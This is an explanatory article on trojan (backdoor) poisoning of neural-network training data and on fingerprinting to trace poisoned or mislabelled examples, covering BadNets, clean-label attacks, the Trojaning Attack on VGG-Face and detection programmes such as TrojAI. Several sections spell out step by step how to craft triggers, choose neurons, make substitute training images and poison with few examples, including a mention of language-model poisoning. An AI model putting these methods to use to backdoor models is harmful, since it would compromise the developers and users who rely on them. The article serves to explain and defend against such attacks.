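# Trojan poisoning of training data, and fingerprinting to find poisoned or mislabelled training examples

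## Training data, wrong predictions and the question of what caused them

In a trojan attack, also known as a backdoor attack, an attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves normally until an input carries a chosen pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Fingerprinting helps developers investigate such an attack afterwards. They store a short list of numbers for every training example. When the model makes a suspicious mistake, they look up the training examples whose numbers are closest to those of the input it got wrong, and see who supplied them. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, built fingerprinting into a training system for organisations that pool their data. They tested it on the Trojaning Attack, in which the attacker computes the pattern from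 the model itself.

### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. In a face recogniser, the input is a photograph and the classes are the people it can identify. Developers usually build a face recogniser by supervised learning. They collect photographs, label each one with the right name, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as well as possible.

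The model is normally a neural network, a stack of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in those sums, and a modern network has millions or more. Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, explain that the early layers of an image classifier detect simple elements such as edges, while later layers respond to more complex features of the object. The numbers a late layer computes for one photograph are its feature vector, or embedding. In a well-trained recogniser, two photographs of the same person tend to have similar feature vectors even if the lighting and pose differ so much that the pixels have little in common.

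The last layer turns the feature vector into class scores (also known as logits), one for each person. If h is the feature vector, the score for person k is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights belonging to that person and b_k is a constant. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function known as softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

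If a recogniser can identify only Alice, Bob and Carol, and a photograph of Alice gets the scores 5, 2 and 1, softmax turns these into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The model then labels the photograph "Alice".

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, which here is about 0.07. The algorithm takes a small batch of photographs, calculates how their average loss would change with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It goes through the training data this way many times.

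### Poisoned and mislabelled examples

This procedure doesn't check whether a label is correct. If someone had labelled the same photograph of Alice as Bob, the loss would be about 3.07 instead of 0.07, and the algorithm would adjust the weights to make the model more likely to recognise Alice's face as Bob's.

A mislabelled example is a training example given a wrong label by mistake, for instance because an annotator clicked on the wrong name. A poisoned example is one that an attacker made or altered to change what the model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists label flipping, in which the attacker can change only the labels, as a form of data poisoning. A flipped label and a clerical error can leave identical entries in the training set. They differ in who made the change and why, so an investigator needs to know where an example came from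 as well as what is in it.

In a trojan attack, the poisoned examples teach the model to give the attacker's answer when an input contains a pattern called the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies any face as Bill Gates when the image contains a certain symbol, the trigger. Bill Gates is the target class, the class to which the attacker wants triggered inputs assigned. A model with such a hidden response is called trojaned or backdoored. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, by Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), notes that it keeps its original performance on clean inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the trojan. NIST adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model would misbehave often enough for its users to notice.

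The obvious way to plant this response is to put the symbol on photographs of other people and label them "Bill Gates". This is called dirty-label poisoning because the labels are wrong, and a person who looked through the photographs could catch it. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks right to a human because the attacker alters only the images, for instance by putting the symbol on genuine photographs of Gates. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they suit the many situations in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. In malware detection, for example, anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software labels it. Some clean-label attacks use no trigger. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a type in which the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular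 input without altering that input.

### How bad data gets in

Gu and colleagues assume that several parties contribute to one training set, as hospitals or banks might when none has enough data of its own. Bad data can then arrive in three ways. A malicious contributor can add poisoned examples to its share, intruders can do the same through an honest contributor with weak security, and a careless contributor can submit a poor dataset with some wrong labels. Verifying the sender's identity stops none of this, because in every case the data comes from an account that is entitled to send it. It makes sense to expel a malicious contributor, but one whose server was broken into needs to repair the server, and a careless one needs to correct its labels.

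Developers collect much of their training data from the web rather than receiving it from contributors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. Some large datasets are spread across many internet domains, and some of those domains expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and change the files, and developers who still trust the address will download them.

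NIST lists documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, attackers sent mass emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and attackers submitted doctored samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept updating on new data. None of these cases used a hidden trigger of the Bill Gates kind, and Reese and colleagues write that such triggers are not currently seen in the wild. Almost everything known about trojans therefore comes from attacks that researchers staged.

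A trojan can also get into a model without someone contributing bad data. Wang, Hassan and Akhtar point to outside firms that train models for customers, and to ready-made models that already contain a trojan when downloaded. Someone who has only the downloaded model has no training data to search.

### The model, the input and the training data

Work on defending against trojans addresses several easily confused questions, including whether a model is trojaned, whether an input carries a trigger, and which training examples caused a misprediction (a wrong output seen when the model is in use). Answering one of these often does little to answer the others.

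Buyers want to know whether a model is trojaned before they install it. The largest effort on this question was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019 and started work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. Research teams submitted detection software, and NIST tested it on models the teams had not seen. During the programme, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, ranging from tiny networks that detect malicious PDF files to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

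For each model, a detector returned the probability that it was trojaned. The programme eventually scored these answers mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Two approaches came to dominate. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but was much less effective on large networks. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would force the model to give a particular answer. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

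False alarms were a persistent problem. Some came from ordinary misclassification, and others from what the programme called natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. Even when an alarm is correct, the buyer learns only that the model has a trojan, not which training examples caused it. Reese and colleagues state that finding poisoned data within a corpus was outside the programme's initial scope, apart from limited exploration.

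Someone who is already running a model may want to detect inputs that carry a trigger and reject them. STRIP, one method that Reese and colleagues describe, overlays the input with other images and measures how much the predictions vary. A photograph of Alice should become hard to recognise when blended with other pictures. If the prediction stays "Bill Gates" whatever the overlay, a trigger is probably overriding everything else in the image. STRIP can block an attack, but it reveals nothing about how the trojan got into the model.

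Fingerprinting was devised for traceback, which means finding the training examples responsible for an observed misprediction. Shan and colleagues assume that the investigator has the input, the wrong answer, the model and the full training data. A TrojAI detector had far less to work with. A developer who screens the training data in advance also has less, because at that stage nobody knows what the attack is meant to do. Screening can also fail if an attacker breaks into the server after the check and before training begins, as Shan and colleagues mention. Traceback complements such defences. It comes too late to prevent the first error, but it can show which supplier to drop or which server to secure.

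### Why training leaves no trail

Engineers can often trace a wrong output from an ordinary program back through the steps that produced it, but they can't trace a neural network's wrong prediction back through its training in the same way. Each batch of photographs adjusts the same weights, starting from the values left by earlier batches. After many passes through the data, each weight reflects thousands of photographs, and ordinary training keeps no record of which photographs changed it or by how much. Shan and colleagues compare this to what forensic investigators call dependency explosion, where so many events could have contributed to an outcome that tracing the links between them becomes hopeless.

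Some training methods limit the mixing. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposes dividing the training data into portions, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers, so each photograph affects only one model. Photographs in the same portion still affect the same weights, though, and most developers train a single network on all their data.

Distributed training makes the cause of a wrong prediction harder to find. In federated learning, contributors keep their data on their own machines and send only changes to the model to a central server, which averages them. Gu and colleagues argue that this completely breaks the links between the data, the contributors and the model. When the model makes an error, the server's operator has no training examples to inspect.

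Trial and error is not a practical way to find poisoned examples, because they work as a group. If a hundred photographs planted the Bill Gates trigger, retraining without one of them will probably leave the trojan in place, and that photograph will seem harmless. Testing every possible group is infeasible, because a training set of only 1,000 photographs has about 10^301 subsets.

A model may also make a wrong prediction when nobody has poisoned its training data. Shan and colleagues point out that the model may simply not be very accurate, or that the error can come from an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model trained on clean data. A search for the training examples that most resemble the input will still return some in these cases, because it returns the closest matches however weak the resemblance.

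### Measuring the attack and the search

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. If a tester adds the symbol to 200 photographs of people other than Bill Gates, and the recogniser labels 190 of them as Gates, the rate is 95%.

How often a trigger works also affects how easy the trojan is to find. In one TrojAI round on language models, detectors from four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On twelve models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round, on question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered the median submission's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

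Precision and recall measure how well a traceback method works. Suppose that 100 of the recogniser's 10,000 training photographs are poisoned, and that the method flags 120, of which 90 are poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Accuracy would not be a useful measure, since a method that flagged nothing would be right about 9,900 photographs and score 99%.

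The 30 innocent photographs in this example may belong to honest contributors, so Shan and colleagues insist on very high precision in a tool that can lead to accusations. They also want high recall, because several parties may have planted the poison together, and a method that misses some of it could leave one of them unidentified.

Many methods rank the training examples from most to least suspicious and let the user decide where to stop. If the top 50 photographs are all poisoned, stopping there gives a precision of 100% but a recall of only 50%. Going further down the ranking usually raises recall but lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the whole ranking in one number. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the share of poisoned examples in the data, which is 0.01 here.

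## How poisoned examples make a model fail when it is used

### Dirty-label poisoning, step by step

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples from other classes and relabels them as the target class. The developer then trains the model as usual, and the attacker later presents an input with the trigger.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels into the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen training images, relabelled those images as class 0, and trained models at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. They measured each model's accuracy on untouched images and the attack success rate on images with the square. They excluded images that really belong to class 0 from the second test, because a correct answer on those would count as a success for the attacker.

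The method goes back to two papers from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an untrusted firm to train a model. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel and the attacker's label to the copies, and retrained the network. They repeated this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The attack success rate was at least 99.91% every time, while the error on clean digits, normally 0.5%, rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In some runs they also had to adjust the training settings, which a contributor who only supplies data could not do.

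The researchers then attacked a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 images. They wanted it to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They trained three trojaned models, one for each sticker design: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. These models made the intended mistake on 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the sticker, respectively. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three trojaned models, compared with 90.0% for the clean model. However, the bomb model's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was only 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the clean model.

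In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add examples. They used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. After they pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labelled all 57 photographs as one target person, the recogniser identified about 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the target. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning, and different glasses never triggered the misidentification.

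The choice of pattern strongly affected how well the attack worked. When the researchers made the glasses faint in the training images, 57 examples were still enough for the attack to work with purple sunglasses, but with large black-framed glasses it worked only 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. In both 2017 papers the attacker picks the pattern freely, unlike in the Trojaning Attack.

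### Why training adopts the trigger

Class scores show how a trigger can overrule a face. Suppose a recogniser knows only Alice and Bob, and Alice is the target class. A clean photograph of Bob gets a score of 6 for Bob and 1 for Alice, so the probability of Alice is

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(6)) = 0.7%

Now suppose that one number in the feature vector is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and that training has given this number a weight of 8 in Alice's score. Adding the trigger to Bob's photograph raises Alice's score from 1 to 9. Bob's score is still 6, and the probability of Alice becomes

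exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(6)) = 95%

Without the trigger, the number is 0, so its weight adds nothing to the score, however large the weight is, and a test on clean photographs misses the trojan. The trigger can also fail. If Bob's score had been 10, Alice's score of 9 would have given her a probability of only 27%. Attackers can make the trigger more likely to work by using a stronger version on the final input than they used in training.

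The weight of 8 comes from ordinary training. With the loss described earlier, each training example changes Alice's weights by an amount proportional to

(y − p) h

where h is the feature vector, p is the probability the model gives to Alice, and y is 1 if the label is "Alice" and 0 if it is "Bob". For a triggered photograph of Bob with the label "Alice", y − p starts at 0.993, close to its maximum. The update raises Alice's weights for everything active in the feature vector, which includes Bob's facial features as well as the trigger. Clean photographs of Bob then pull the weights for his facial features back down, because their label is "Bob". No clean photograph contains the trigger, so nothing pulls its weight down. On the poisoned examples, the trigger predicts the label better than any facial feature does, and its weight grows until the model fits them.

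Training can make some neurons in a real network respond almost only to the trigger, even though none were set aside for it in advance. In one of their traffic-sign models, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis of a single neuron that separates two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of one class and relabels those examples. When π is small, the effect on clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger) is proportional to π², so poisoning a tenth as many examples has about a hundredth of the effect. If the model's features are fixed before training, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker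 who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If a feature can adapt to the trigger, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction in poisoned examples requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong.

The second result assumes that the feature has already lined up with the trigger. But when the researchers trained full networks on three image collections, weaker triggers were again enough to attack those that could adapt their features, so neural networks' useful ability to learn new features also makes them easier to attack.

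### Poisoning with correct labels

A clean-label attacker has a harder task. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to a photograph of Alice and keeps the label "Alice". Once the model recognises her face with scores of 6 for Alice and 1 for Bob, y − p is only 0.007, about 150 times smaller than for the relabelled photograph of Bob. The model can already predict the label from her face, so training gives little weight to the trigger.

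One solution is to choose a trigger that stands out from everything natural images contain. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so in *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for the pattern that differs most from this natural variation. Under a simple model of natural images, that pattern is a checkerboard. They add the same checkerboard to every poisoned image, whatever the picture shows, by lightening and darkening alternate pixels by a small amount, for instance 10 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

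Clean-label attacks without a trigger work differently, since they aim at one particular input, such as a certain photograph of Bob. In the method of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker would start from a photograph of Alice, b, and look for an altered version x that makes the following sum small:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

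Here t is the photograph of Bob, f gives the feature vector of an image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term brings the poisoned example close to Bob's photograph in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the original, so a person still sees Alice and agrees with the label. Training has to move the boundary between the two classes to put the altered image on Alice's side. Because Bob's photograph is close to that image in feature space, it can end up on Alice's side too.

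This works reliably if the attacker has the network that computes the feature vectors. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that other networks compute different vectors. Training from scratch also changes the features as the model learns. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) therefore matches gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's weights. The attacker works out which change in the weights would make the model call Bob's photograph "Alice", then alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the weights the same way. This was the first method to cause such a targeted error in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection of photographs.

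### What an investigator can find

Dirty-label poisoning leaves the plainest evidence, but an investigator still has to find the right files. Chen and colleagues tried counting the images under each label, but the number of clean images per label already varied so much that a few extra didn't stand out. They also discarded the 5% of images whose pixels were furthest from the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned examples from the two attacks they checked. A trained model provides more information. If some of its neurons respond to the trigger, those neurons will activate on both a triggered input and the poisoned examples, whoever's face they show.

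When a clean-label attack uses a trigger, the pattern is still in the training images, but checks for inconsistent labels are less effective, as *HalluProbe* (2026) notes. Poison made by the *Poison Frogs!* method looks right to a human but lies in the wrong part of feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes altered frog images that surround an airplane in feature space. Searching for the training examples closest to the misclassified airplane may reveal the frogs, provided the trained model still places them there. The same search may miss poison made by gradient matching, which doesn't require the poisoned examples to be close to the target in feature space.

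No method can recognise every trigger from the data alone. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the training data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. The paper's detection method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Other methods rely on different assumptions, which an attacker can try to violate.

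### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The 57 sunglasses photographs made up only about 0.01% of the face data, but there were fewer than 500 images per person on average. If 57 photographs were added to a typical person's images, they would be roughly a tenth of the total for that person.

Later attacks work with a smaller share of poisoned examples. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, used two standard dirty-label triggers and changed only how they chose which images to poison. They computed feature vectors with a ready-made network, grouped the vectors into one cluster for each image they planned to poison, and chose the image nearest each cluster's centre. They poisoned 20 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and between 23 and 150 images in two other collections. The attacks succeeded 96.30% of the time on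 average.

Clean-label attacks can now succeed with similar numbers, though the results depend heavily on the data. The checkerboard trigger gave these results:

| Training set | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 50,000 | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 of 162,770 | 0.04% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 of 50,000 | 10% | 96.39% |
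| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 of 129,395 | 40% | 83.76% |

On the ImageNet classes, the attacker had to alter 520 images, two fifths of the target class's images, and the success rate fell to 59.23% when only 460 were altered. Success also depends on the type of network. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, a small vision transformer gave the attacker's answer only 35.77% of the time. The trigger matters even more. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, five of the nine older clean-label attacks that Yang, Huang and colleagues tested succeeded less than 1% of the time.

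Under some conditions, one poisoned example is enough for an attack to succeed. A single checkerboard image in CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of 74.41%. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example can suffice for linear models and simple neural networks, even if the attacker has seen none of the other training data. In the researchers' test on CIFAR-10, reduced to telling vehicles from animals, the attack succeeded every time. However, the attack was conspicuous, because the pattern added to the final input was about four times as large, measured over all its pixels, as the largest normal image. The researchers did not study whether a defender would notice.

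*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a language model need not grow in proportion to the training set. Investigators may therefore have to search a larger dataset with no more poisoned examples to find.

### Random label errors and adversarial examples

Twenty ordinary labelling mistakes would be unlikely to do comparable damage. Suppose 100 wrongly labelled examples each change the weights by the same amount. If all the changes are in the same direction, the total is 100 times a single change. If the directions are random and independent, most of the effect cancels out, and the total is typically about √100, or 10, times a single change. Poisoned examples with the same trigger and label are close to the first case, while photographs of different people under randomly chosen wrong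 names are closer to the second.

Genuine labelling mistakes are sometimes systematic. An annotator who keeps confusing Bob with his brother produces errors that reinforce one another, and the model may learn the same confusion. But it will then make the mistake on clean photographs too, so an ordinary accuracy test can reveal it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg make a similar point about an earlier poisoning attack that used no trigger and made a model misclassify almost everything in one class.

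Adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, require no change to the training data. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues explain that adversarial attacks assume an honestly trained model, whereas a trojan attack compromises the model itself. The adversarial attacker has to find an alteration that works on the finished model. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier adversarial attack on face recognisers that needed glasses made specially for each wearer. Different people can trigger a trojan by wearing the same ordinary sunglasses.

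Trojan and adversarial attacks can be hard to tell apart from the wrong answer alone, because some adversarial patterns, like trojan triggers, work on many images. The two attacks can also interact. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial changes to clean images pushed trojaned models towards the target class unusually often.

A model trained without the poison can help show whether poisoned examples caused a mistake. When Yang, Huang and colleagues added the checkerboard to inputs for clean models, those models chose the target class at most 5.20% of the time, so the high success rates in their experiments came from the poisoned examples. An investigator who suspects one contributor can retrain without that contributor's data and try the same input again. If the new model makes the same mistake, that contributor's data cannot be the whole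 explanation.

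## The Trojaning Attack: a trigger computed from the model itself

The poisoning attacks described so far begin before training, when the attacker slips examples into the data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who starts from a finished model. Developers often publish their models but withhold the training data for privacy or copyright reasons. The attacker downloads such a model, alters its weights so that it responds to a trigger, and publishes the altered version. This attacker can read and change every weight, but plays no part in the original training and never sees the training or test data used for it.

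The main demonstration used VGG-Face, a public face recogniser that identifies 2,622 people. The target class was the actor A. J. Buckley. After the attack, the model still recognised the actress Abigail Breslin in a clean photograph, but identified her as Buckley when the photograph carried a small semi-transparent stamp. It also identified stamped photographs of Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott as Buckley, though neither was among the 2,622 people.

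In *BadNets*, the attacker picks a pattern and training makes some neurons respond to it. Liu and colleagues found that this hardly works for someone who has only a downloaded model. An arbitrary logo has a small effect on most neurons and no large effect on any. Retraining has to enlarge many weights to turn these small effects into a wrong answer, which makes the model worse at recognising clean faces. They therefore chose a neuron inside the network first, then computed a pattern that makes it fire strongly, and only then connected that neuron to the target class.

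### Computing the trigger

The attacker first draws a mask, a grid with a 1 for each pixel where the trigger may go and a 0 for every other pixel. The mask sets the trigger's shape and position, for instance a square in the bottom-right corner or the outline of the Apple logo, but not its colours.

The attacker then chooses a neuron in one of the inner layers. Some neurons barely react to the pixels inside the mask, whatever their colours, and Liu and colleagues noticed that these tend to have weak connections to the neighbouring layers. They therefore chose the neuron t with the largest value of

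Σ_j |W(j, t)|

where W(j, t) is the weight from neuron j in the preceding layer to neuron t. This rule looks back only one layer, so it can misjudge how strongly the pixels affect a neuron, but they found it good enough in practice.

To find the colours, the attacker uses the same kind of step-by-step adjustment as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The quantity to reduce is

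cost = (v₁ − f₁(x))² + (v₂ − f₂(x))² + …

where x is the image, f₁(x) is the value of the first chosen neuron and v₁ is the high value that the attacker wants it to reach. If the attacker chooses only one neuron, there is only one term. The image starts with random values inside the mask and zeros outside it. Each step changes it to

x − r · (M ∘ ∂cost/∂x)

where ∂cost/∂x shows how the cost would change with each pixel, M is the mask, ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and r sets the size of the step. Multiplying by the mask cancels every change outside the trigger's area. The search ends when the cost is low enough or after a fixed number of steps.

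Suppose an image has three pixels, the neuron's value is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃, and the attacker wants it to reach 10. The mask covers the first two pixels, which each start at 0.5, and the third is 0, so the neuron's value starts at 0.5. The derivatives of the cost with respect to the three pixels are −38, 19 and −57, and the mask replaces the last of these with 0. One step with a step size of 0.01 changes the pixels to 0.88, 0.31 and 0, which raises the neuron's value to 1.45. Further steps bring it closer to 10. With smaller weights on the first two pixels, the value would have risen more slowly.

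In VGG-Face, the selection rule picked neuron 81 in layer FC6, and the search raised its value from 0 to 107.06. Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with a randomly chosen neuron, whose value stayed at 0. They tested both resulting models on images from VGG-Face's own data, which they had not used in the attack. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of these images with neuron 81, compared with 47.4% with the random neuron. Accuracy on clean images was also higher with neuron 81, at 71.7% compared with 57.3%.

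In one comparison, a trigger computed for an inner neuron worked on all of the original images, while a trigger computed to raise the target's output directly worked on only 18.7%. The search for the second trigger had raised the target's output to 0.987, but on an image that was blank outside the mask. In a real photograph, the face also affects the output. Choosing the output neuron also leaves no later layers to retrain, so the attacker can't strengthen the trigger's effect afterwards.

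### Replacing the missing photographs

The attacker now needs examples of all 2,622 people, so that the retrained model still recognizes them. The real photographs are unavailable, so the attacker computes a substitute image for each person. The attacker starts with an average of many faces from an unrelated public collection and again adjusts the pixels, this time without a mask, to bring the model's output for that person close to 1.

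Most stand-ins look nothing like the person they represent, but they can replace photographs in retraining because they activate the features the model associates with that person.

The raw stand-ins contain sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and scattered patches that resemble noses and ears. Retraining could teach the model to rely on this noise. After each step, the attacker therefore replaces the image x with a smoother image y that makes the following sum small:

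½ Σ_n (x_n − y_n)² + λ V(y)

The first term keeps y close to x, V(y) measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the balance between the two. In one comparison, smoothing raised the retrained model's accuracy on clean original images from 69.7% to 71.4%. The attack success rate changed little, from 98.9% without smoothing to 98.5% with it.

### Connecting the trigger to the target

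The retraining set contains two copies of each stand-in, one unchanged and labelled with the person's own name, the other with the trigger added and labelled "A. J. Buckley". Half of the set therefore carries the trigger, a far larger share than in the poisoning attacks on complete training sets described earlier.

The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, which strengthens the connection between that neuron and Buckley's score. Retraining also reduces other weights that feed into his score, so that the network doesn't mistake clean photographs of other people for him. Unlike the attacker in the earlier example with Alice and Bob, this one has made sure in advance that the trigger produces a large number somewhere in the network.

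The stand-ins were essential. Liu and colleagues first tried incremental learning, a way of adding new abilities to a model without its old training data. They trained VGG-Face on triggered photographs from another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has no people in common with VGG-Face's data. The trigger then worked on 99% of photographs from that collection but on only 36% of the original images. Incremental learning changes the weights only slightly, to preserve what the model has learned, so the model's recognition of a familiar face still outweighed the trigger. A stranger's face gives no class a strong score, so the trigger can change the result more easily.

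They also tried to use an arbitrary logo as the trigger. They added the logo to some of the original training data, looked for neurons whose values changed, and increased the weights from those neurons to the class scores. Clean accuracy fell to 65%, and the trigger worked on only 64% of the original images. Many neurons reacted to the logo, but none reacted much more strongly than the rest.

### Results on face recognition

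The full attack with a trigger shaped like the Apple logo reduced accuracy on the original data from 78.0% to 75.4%. With the trigger added, the model assigned 95.5% of the original images and 100% of the outside images (from Labeled Faces in the Wild) to the target class. The paper's overview gives 75.4% as the accuracy before the attack, but its detailed results show that this is the trojaned model's accuracy.

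Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model's feature vectors could still match photographs of people it had never been trained on. On clean photographs, the score was 91.6%, the same as before the attack, so a buyer using the recogniser this way would have seen no loss of quality.

The trigger's design made a large difference:

| What varied | Setting | Accuracy on clean original images | Success on original images | Success on outside images |
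|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Size | 4% of the image | 55.2% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Size | 7% | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Size | 10% | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Transparency | 0% (opaque) | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Transparency | 30% | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Transparency | 50% | 72.0% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| Transparency | 70% | 71.8% | 36.2% | 91.0% |
| Shape | Square | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Shape | Apple logo | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
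| Shape | Watermark | 74.8% | 59.1% | 100% |

A larger trigger made the attack more successful and reduced clean accuracy less, because the model could more easily distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but it was also easier for people to see. Making the trigger more transparent hid it better and hardly affected clean accuracy, but the attack's success rate on the original images fell from 98.8% to 36.2%. The paper's overview describes the Apple logo as 70% transparent, which is hard to reconcile with the 36.2% success rate. It may mean 70% opaque.

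The watermark did worse than the other shapes because it was spread over the whole image. Some layers of VGG-Face divide the image into regions and pass on only the largest value from each. A thinly spread pattern is less likely than a compact one to supply that value.

Using more neurons made the trigger less effective. With one chosen neuron, the trigger worked on 86.8% of the original images. With two it worked on 81.3%, and with all the neurons in the layer on 53.4%, because many of them were hard to activate. The best layer was usually in the middle of the network. Neurons near the input respond to only a small part of the trigger, while choosing neurons near the output leaves few weights to retrain.

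### Time and other kinds of model

On a laptop without a graphics processor, computing the trigger for VGG-Face took 12.7 minutes, making the stand-ins took 5,000 minutes, and retraining took 218 minutes. Making the stand-ins took longest because the attacker needs them for all 2,622 people, and each person takes almost two minutes. Liu and colleagues write in the paper that the attack can be completed within a day, but these times add up to more than three and a half days, and their conference slides give the time as "several days". That is still shorter than the original training of such a model, which could take weeks or months.

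The same method worked on four other models. For a model that recognises spoken digits, the trigger was a short burst of noise. When the noise took up 5% of a recording's length, the model output the digit the attacker chose for 82.8% of the original recordings, and at 15% it did so for all of them. For a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, the trigger was a sequence of five words, which produced a positive verdict 90.8% of the time. An age recogniser put every triggered face into the age group the attacker chose. In a driving simulator, a billboard made the car turn right and leave the road.

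Retraining a trojaned model for another purpose did not completely remove the effect. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the trojaned age recogniser to recognise gender. The retrained model's accuracy was 76.2% on clean photographs but 56.0% on photographs with the trigger. A clean age recogniser retrained in the same way scored 76.7% and 74.8% respectively. The old target class no longer existed, so the attacker could cause errors but not choose the answer.

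### Detecting the altered model

Liu and colleagues suggested detecting trojaned models by looking at their mistakes. When they plotted the wrong answers of the trojaned face recogniser, the target class stood out, whereas the original model's mistakes were spread almost evenly across the classes. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues found that this check consistently failed on one of their trojaned models, a traffic-sign recogniser attacked with the *BadNets* method.

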